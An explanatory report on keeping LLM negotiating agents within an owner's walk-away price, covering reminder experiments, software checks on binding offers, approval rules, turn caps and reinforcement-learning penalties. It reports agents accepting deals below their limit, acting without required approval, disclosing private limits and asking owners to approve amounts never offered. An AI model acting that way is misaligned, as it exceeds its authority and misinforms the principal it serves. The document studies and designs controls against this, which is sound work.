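The matched-offer experiment can show what a reminder restores. The limits and the buyer's script stay as before, and the four arms are:

1. **Stated once.** The limit appears only in the system prompt.
2. **Repeated every turn.** The software also adds the reminder before each of the agent's turns and removes it afterward.
3. **Repeated before acceptance.** The software adds the reminder only when the tempting formal offer arrives.
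4. **Neutral message.** The software adds the message about the pickup point before each turn and removes it afterward.

The tester makes the tempting offer on copies of the dialogues at turns 5 and 80. The first and third arms differ only in these copies, so they can share main dialogues. For a closer comparison with the third arm, the tester can add the neutral message to another copy of the same dialogues, which takes only one more reply per copy.

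In the third arm, the reminder should arrive with the offer, before the agent decides. If the software sent it only after the agent accepted, and then asked the agent to reconsider, the agent would get a second decision that agents in the other arms don't get. An agent that accepts 10% of the time, independently on each occasion, would accept twice in a row only 1% of the time, so the drop caused by the second decision would be wrongly attributed to the reminder.

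Suppose the agent accepts the offer 10% of the time at turn 5 in every arm. These invented rates show how to read the results at turn 80:

| Stated once | Every turn | Before acceptance | Neutral | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% | The limit has lost influence over the decision, and one reminder at the right moment restores it. |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% | Regular reminders changed how the agent bargained along the way, perhaps by limiting its concessions. A single late reminder can't undo those concessions. |
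| 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Interrupting the agent helps, whether or not the message mentions the limit. |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | The agent isn't breaching for lack of a reminder. Pressure, its own concessions or a failure to compare the two prices are more likely causes. |

The rates at turn 5 matter just as much. Suppose reminders cut the breach rate from 10% to 5% at turn 5 and from 20% to 15% at turn 80. The agent is more careful at both turns, but its breach rate still rises by ten points between them, so the reminders haven't stopped the erosion.

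A recall probe on another copy helps interpret the first row. If agents in the stated-once arm can still give their limit as $400, the reminder is helping them apply a number they already have; otherwise, it is probably restoring the number itself. The tester should also count how often agents reveal their limit in each arm, because repeating $400 just before every message might make them more likely to mention it.

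Showing that reminders reduce erosion takes more trials than showing that they reduce breaches, because the tester has to compare two changes in rate rather than two rates. With the rates in the first row, the earlier formula gives about 340 independent trials per arm at each turn, compared with about 200 to tell 10% from 20%. The three sets of main dialogues would then take 81,600 replies. For low breach rates, the tester should report Wilson intervals, as Gamage does, because they stay accurate near zero. For example, two breaches in 200 trials give an interval from 0.3% to 3.6%.

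A small extension can measure how long a reminder keeps working. The software sends one reminder at turn 40 and leaves it in the context. The tester then makes the tempting offer in separate copies of the negotiation at turns 41, 45, 50, 60 and 80. The breach rate should fall at first and then move back toward the rate in the stated-once arm. The speed of that return shows how often the software has to repeat the limit.

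Gamage proposes a related measure, the safe turn depth, defined as the turn at which compliance falls below 50%. When Mistral Large 3 was told not to use bullet points and had the extra tool descriptions in its context, the safe turn depth was between turns 10 and 11. An agent that breached its limit half the time would be useless, so a principal would need a much stricter threshold, such as the turn at which the breach rate first exceeds 1%.

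## Enforcing the limit by software, approval or training

Some agents will breach their limits even when reminded regularly. The most dependable remedy is to have ordinary software check each offer and acceptance before it reaches the buyer. For a limit on price alone, this takes one comparison, which works as well at turn 80 as at turn 5. The check is harder to build when a deal's value depends on other terms, and the principal may then have to approve deals personally. Training can also reduce the number of breaches an agent attempts, but the published training runs used negotiations of ten rounds or fewer.

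### Checking every binding act

For the laptop sale, the check could work like this:

1. Store the $400 limit outside the dialogue, in a record that only the owner can change.
2. Have the agent make offers and acceptances as formal actions, separate from its messages, and tell the buyer that only these actions are binding.
3. Hold each action and its accompanying message before sending them. For an acceptance, take the terms from the buyer's actual offer, because the agent may misstate them.
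4. Compare the price with the limit in force at that moment, and send the action if the price is at least $400.
5. If the price is lower, send nothing and tell the agent privately, "Not sent: $380 is below the owner's limit of $400. Refuse, name a higher price or end the talks."
6. Check the agent's next action in the same way. After two failures, send a standard refusal or end the talks.
7. Log every blocked action with its turn number.

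The log is needed because a working check hides erosion. If blocked actions become more common between turns 5 and 80 while the offer stays the same, the agent's own adherence to the limit is getting worse.

The software check that enforces the limit also needs testing. *Concordat* (2026) describes agent software that deducts any budget an agent hands to another agent from the first agent's own budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own budget.

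### What to do after blocking an offer

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of control on a seller's agent in *Organizational Control Layer*. The agent, which ran on Qwen-plus, negotiated for up to ten rounds with each of 50 simulated buyers designed to cause trouble. The seller's minimum was 90 and the buyer's maximum was 120.

| Control | Negotiations with a violation | Deals without a violation | Average rounds |
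|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Rules in the prompt | 98% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Check on the minimum price only | 42% | 50% | 3.3 |
| All checks, blocking only | 0% | 60% | 8.5 |
| All checks, with a replacement offer | 0% | 94% | 3.1 |

Most of these violations may be unrelated to the seller's limit. They include privacy failures and prices above the buyer's maximum, which the software had access to. That probably explains why so many violations remained when the software checked only the minimum price.

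The 94% success rate is also too optimistic for a real sale. Every replacement offer had to pass the checks, so it was always a price the buyer could afford. The laptop owner's software wouldn't have access to the buyer's maximum, so it couldn't steer the agent toward it.

Replacing a blocked price with the limit itself, as this software did, is a poor choice for the owner. If the agent tries to offer $390 and the software offers the $400 limit instead, the owner gains nothing from a sale at that price. Repeating the agent's last valid price, such as $405, would be better.

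Another option is to let the agent revise a rejected action. Shi and colleagues tested this in a separate comparison, allowing one revision per rejected action. Only 74 of 120 revisions passed and went through, but 92% of negotiations still ended in a deal without a violation, compared with 88% when the system replaced rejected actions automatically. That difference could easily be due to chance.

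### Why the check barely improved overall performance

Liu added a software check on binding acts to one model, Qwen3.5-9B, in SovereignNegotiation-Bench.

| Share of episodes | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Deal beyond the limit | 4% | 0% |
| Act without a required approval | 12% | 2% |
| Disclosure of private information or the limit | 54% | 57% |
| Any deal | 59% | 54% |
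| Faithful success | 30% | 33% |

The check worked as intended, but the three-point rise in faithful success wasn't statistically significant (95% interval from −0.5 to 5.8 points). Faithful success requires the right outcome with no unauthorized act and no improper disclosure, so an episode in which the agent has already revealed its limit still counts as a failure even if the software then blocks a bad deal.

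If the software stops the agent from accepting $380 from a buyer who would pay $450, the agent still has to negotiate a valid price. The share of episodes that ended in a deal fell by five percentage points, so some episodes with a blocked deal probably ended without one.

The check had no effect on disclosure because it didn't cover the agent's messages. A message filter could help, but simple filters can block messages they should allow. The privacy check used by Shi and colleagues looks for words such as "password", so it would also block a warning never to send one. A similar filter for low prices might block "I can't accept $380."

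### When the price passes but the deal is too low

Suppose the buyer offers $410 for the laptop with delivery included, and the courier costs the owner $22. A check on price alone passes the offer, because $410 is above the $400 limit. But the owner receives only $388, which is $12 less than walking away is worth.

The software should compare the limit with what the owner keeps:

net value = price × (1 − fee rate) − delivery − cost of any extras

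With no website fee, the lowest acceptable price including delivery is $422. If the website takes a 3% fee, the lowest acceptable price rises to 422 / 0.97, or about $435. The agent doesn't need to do this calculation, but it does have to enter every term in the formal offer.

Side payments are easy to miss. The offer form used by Bergemann and colleagues has a field for side offers, but their payoff formula uses only the price. Selling a laptop for $400 with a free $40 bag would not break the seller's limit under that formula.

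When a negotiation covers several issues, the software also needs the owner's valuation of each one. It can't check an offer of $420 with a one-year warranty against the limit until the owner puts a cost on the warranty. In *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark for trade negotiations, software checks before signing whether each term is allowed, but not whether the agreement is weak. An owner who can't price every term could set separate rules instead, such as "no warranty", though the software would then reject some good packages.

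Uncertain costs make a limit even harder to enforce. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026), a study of planning rather than negotiation, found that language-model agents' plans slightly exceeded a money limit in 15–30% of cases. A stricter test removed these overruns but also rejected most of the agents' plans. If delivery might cost from $15 to $40, a check that assumes $40 protects the owner but turns away some profitable sales.

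A commitment in free text, such as "Fine, $380 works", can bypass the check. Telling the buyer that only formal actions count should reduce this risk. But on a platform that offers only a chat box, the software has to interpret every message and will sometimes be wrong.

An agent that negotiates with several buyers at once also needs a shared record of its commitments. Otherwise it could accept two valid offers of $420 for the same laptop. For this reason, *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026), which sets a buyer's price cap outside the language model, includes a penalty for each acceptance beyond the first.

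### Asking for approval or capping the turns

Approval is most useful for terms that the software can't value. The software should enforce the approval requirement, because the models in Liu's tests acted without a required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes. It should also write the approval request from the buyer's actual offer, because in 27% of episodes one model asked the principal to approve an amount that the other side hadn't offered. No other model did so in more than 7%.

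An agent can ask its principal for approval without losing many deals if the principal answers at once. A rule-based agent that always asked when required reached a deal in 82% of scenarios, compared with the roughly 90% in which a valid deal was possible. But the simulated principal replied immediately, and the request used only one of the agent's ten turns. An owner who takes three hours to reply may lose the buyer.

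Suppose 10% of buyers leave while waiting for the owner's approval, and a typical sale at $442 is worth $42 more to the owner than walking away. Requiring approval every time then costs about $4.20 per potential sale. If approval prevents a $20 loss in 1% of those sales, it saves only 20 cents per potential sale. A software check is therefore the better choice for a simple price limit, and the owner can reserve approvals for unusual terms or expensive goods.

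A turn cap gives an agent fewer chances to breach its walk-away limit, so it lowers the cumulative risk even if the risk per turn is constant. It doesn't prevent an early breach, such as accepting $380 at turn 2.

A cap on rounds can also prevent many deals. When Shi and colleagues allowed ten rounds, all 50 negotiations ended in a deal, with or without their control system, after an average of just under five rounds. When they allowed only four, 78% ended in a deal with the control system and 72% without it. A principal should therefore set the cap from a log of valid deals, perhaps at the turn by which 95% of them had closed.

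The agent probably shouldn't see the cap, since Sehgal and colleagues found that a visible countdown made agents much more willing to accept offers.

### Training with a penalty for breaches

Reinforcement learning gives a model numerical rewards as it practices a task and makes the behavior that earned higher rewards more likely. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (April 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues used this method to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer. This study is separate from Liu's benchmark.

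The buyer earned a reward of up to 1 for a good deal, depending on its share of the available gains, and 0 for no deal. An offer above its budget ended the negotiation immediately with a reward of −1, even if the seller hadn't accepted. Over-budget offers fell to about zero within the first few of the 60 training steps.

The trained model also did much better in negotiations over products it hadn't seen:

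| Seller | Over-budget offers before training | After training | Deals before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.4% | 0.1% | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.4% | 0% | 61% | 75% |
| Begging | 7.8% | 0.2% | 59% | 77% |
| Insulting | 19.0% | 0.2% | 35% | 73% |
| Unyielding | 36.7% | 1.2% | 1% | 40% |

The penalty didn't make the model too cautious to close deals. However, without the special training, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort made no over-budget offers to any of these sellers, so switching to a stronger model may be simpler.

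The same lead researchers trained a seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (July 2026). A similar penalty reduced the share of negotiations with a below-cost offer from about 25% to 0.5% in the first 12 training steps. The trained seller made no such offers in 256 test negotiations, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. To keep the simulated buyers within their budgets, the researchers relied on software that rejected any higher bid.

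### When the reward doesn't distinguish a breach from walking away

Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller models without directly penalizing breaches of the limit. They first trained the models to imitate example negotiations, then used reinforcement learning in negotiations against GPT-4.1.

The deal-quality part of the reward was the agent's share of the available gains, from 0 to 1. The laptop agent would earn 0 whether it walked away or sold at $380. Another part of the reward penalized accepting an offer worse than one the agent had already rejected. An agent that refused $340 and then accepted $380 would also avoid this penalty, since $380 is the higher bid.

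When the 8-billion-parameter model was the seller, its breach rate in no-deal cases fell from 4% to 0.5% or less after imitation training. After reinforcement learning, the rate rose to 4% against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini, which it hadn't trained against. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the rise to the reward, which was sometimes positive for closing a deal but never for walking away.

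The 14-billion-parameter model was trained with the same reward, but its breach rate as a seller stayed at or below 0.25% throughout, so a missing penalty doesn't always produce breaches. However, imitation cut the share of possible deals the model closed as a seller against GPT-4.1 from 97.3% to 49.3%, before reinforcement learning raised that share to 99%.

Bergemann and colleagues propose adding an explicit penalty for breaches and training models to respect the limit before rewarding them for better prices. The results with the −1 penalty support the first suggestion, although the models and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison.

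### The training runs were short

Neither study from April tested long negotiations. The buyer trained with the penalty had at most six turns in both training and testing. Bergemann and colleagues capped their negotiations at ten rounds. The later seller study allowed seven messages in training and nine in its hardest test.

Against an unyielding seller, the trained buyer made an over-budget offer in 1.2% of negotiations. If all those negotiations lasted six turns and the risk per turn stayed the same, about 15% of 80-turn negotiations would include such an offer, even without erosion.

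If training ends each practice negotiation at the first over-budget offer, the model never practices continuing after its own mistake. In real use, a software check may block an over-budget offer, such as $390, and let the talks continue. The software should probably remove the failed attempt from the dialogue after the agent corrects it, since models sometimes continue patterns in their own earlier behavior. A tester can check whether removing failed attempts makes a difference by running the matched-offer experiment on the trained model with and without them in its history.

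### Matching remedies to causes

A software check stops a breach whatever its cause, as long as the stored limit is right and the software can value the whole deal. The table pairs causes with other measures that should help. Researchers have tested few of these pairings in negotiations, so most are inferences from the evidence in earlier sections.

| Diagnosed cause | Should help | Unlikely to help by itself |
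|---|---|---|
| The software dropped the limit from the model's input | Sending the limit with every request | Training or firmer wording in the original prompt |
| The agent can't recall the limit or confuses it with another price | A reminder with the exact number when an offer arrives | "Remember your limit", without the number |
| The agent can state the limit but doesn't apply it | A reminder when an offer arrives, or training with a breach penalty | A larger context window |
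| A long context weakens the limit | A reminder near the latest offer, or a shorter context | Moving the limit within the system prompt |
| The agent continues its own concessions | Reminders from the start, or a shorter record of past prices | A single late reminder |
| The buyer's pressure works | A stronger model, or training against stubborn counterparties | A turn cap, if the agent gives in early |
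| The agent gives in near a deadline | Hiding the deadline from the agent | A shorter, visible turn cap |
| The agent applies an outdated limit | One current record that supplies every reminder | More reminders from an old record |
| The agent miscalculates the value of a deal | Software that calculates the net value | Repeating the limit, or checking only the price |
| The risk is the same at every turn | A stronger model or a turn cap | Reminders that begin late in the talks |
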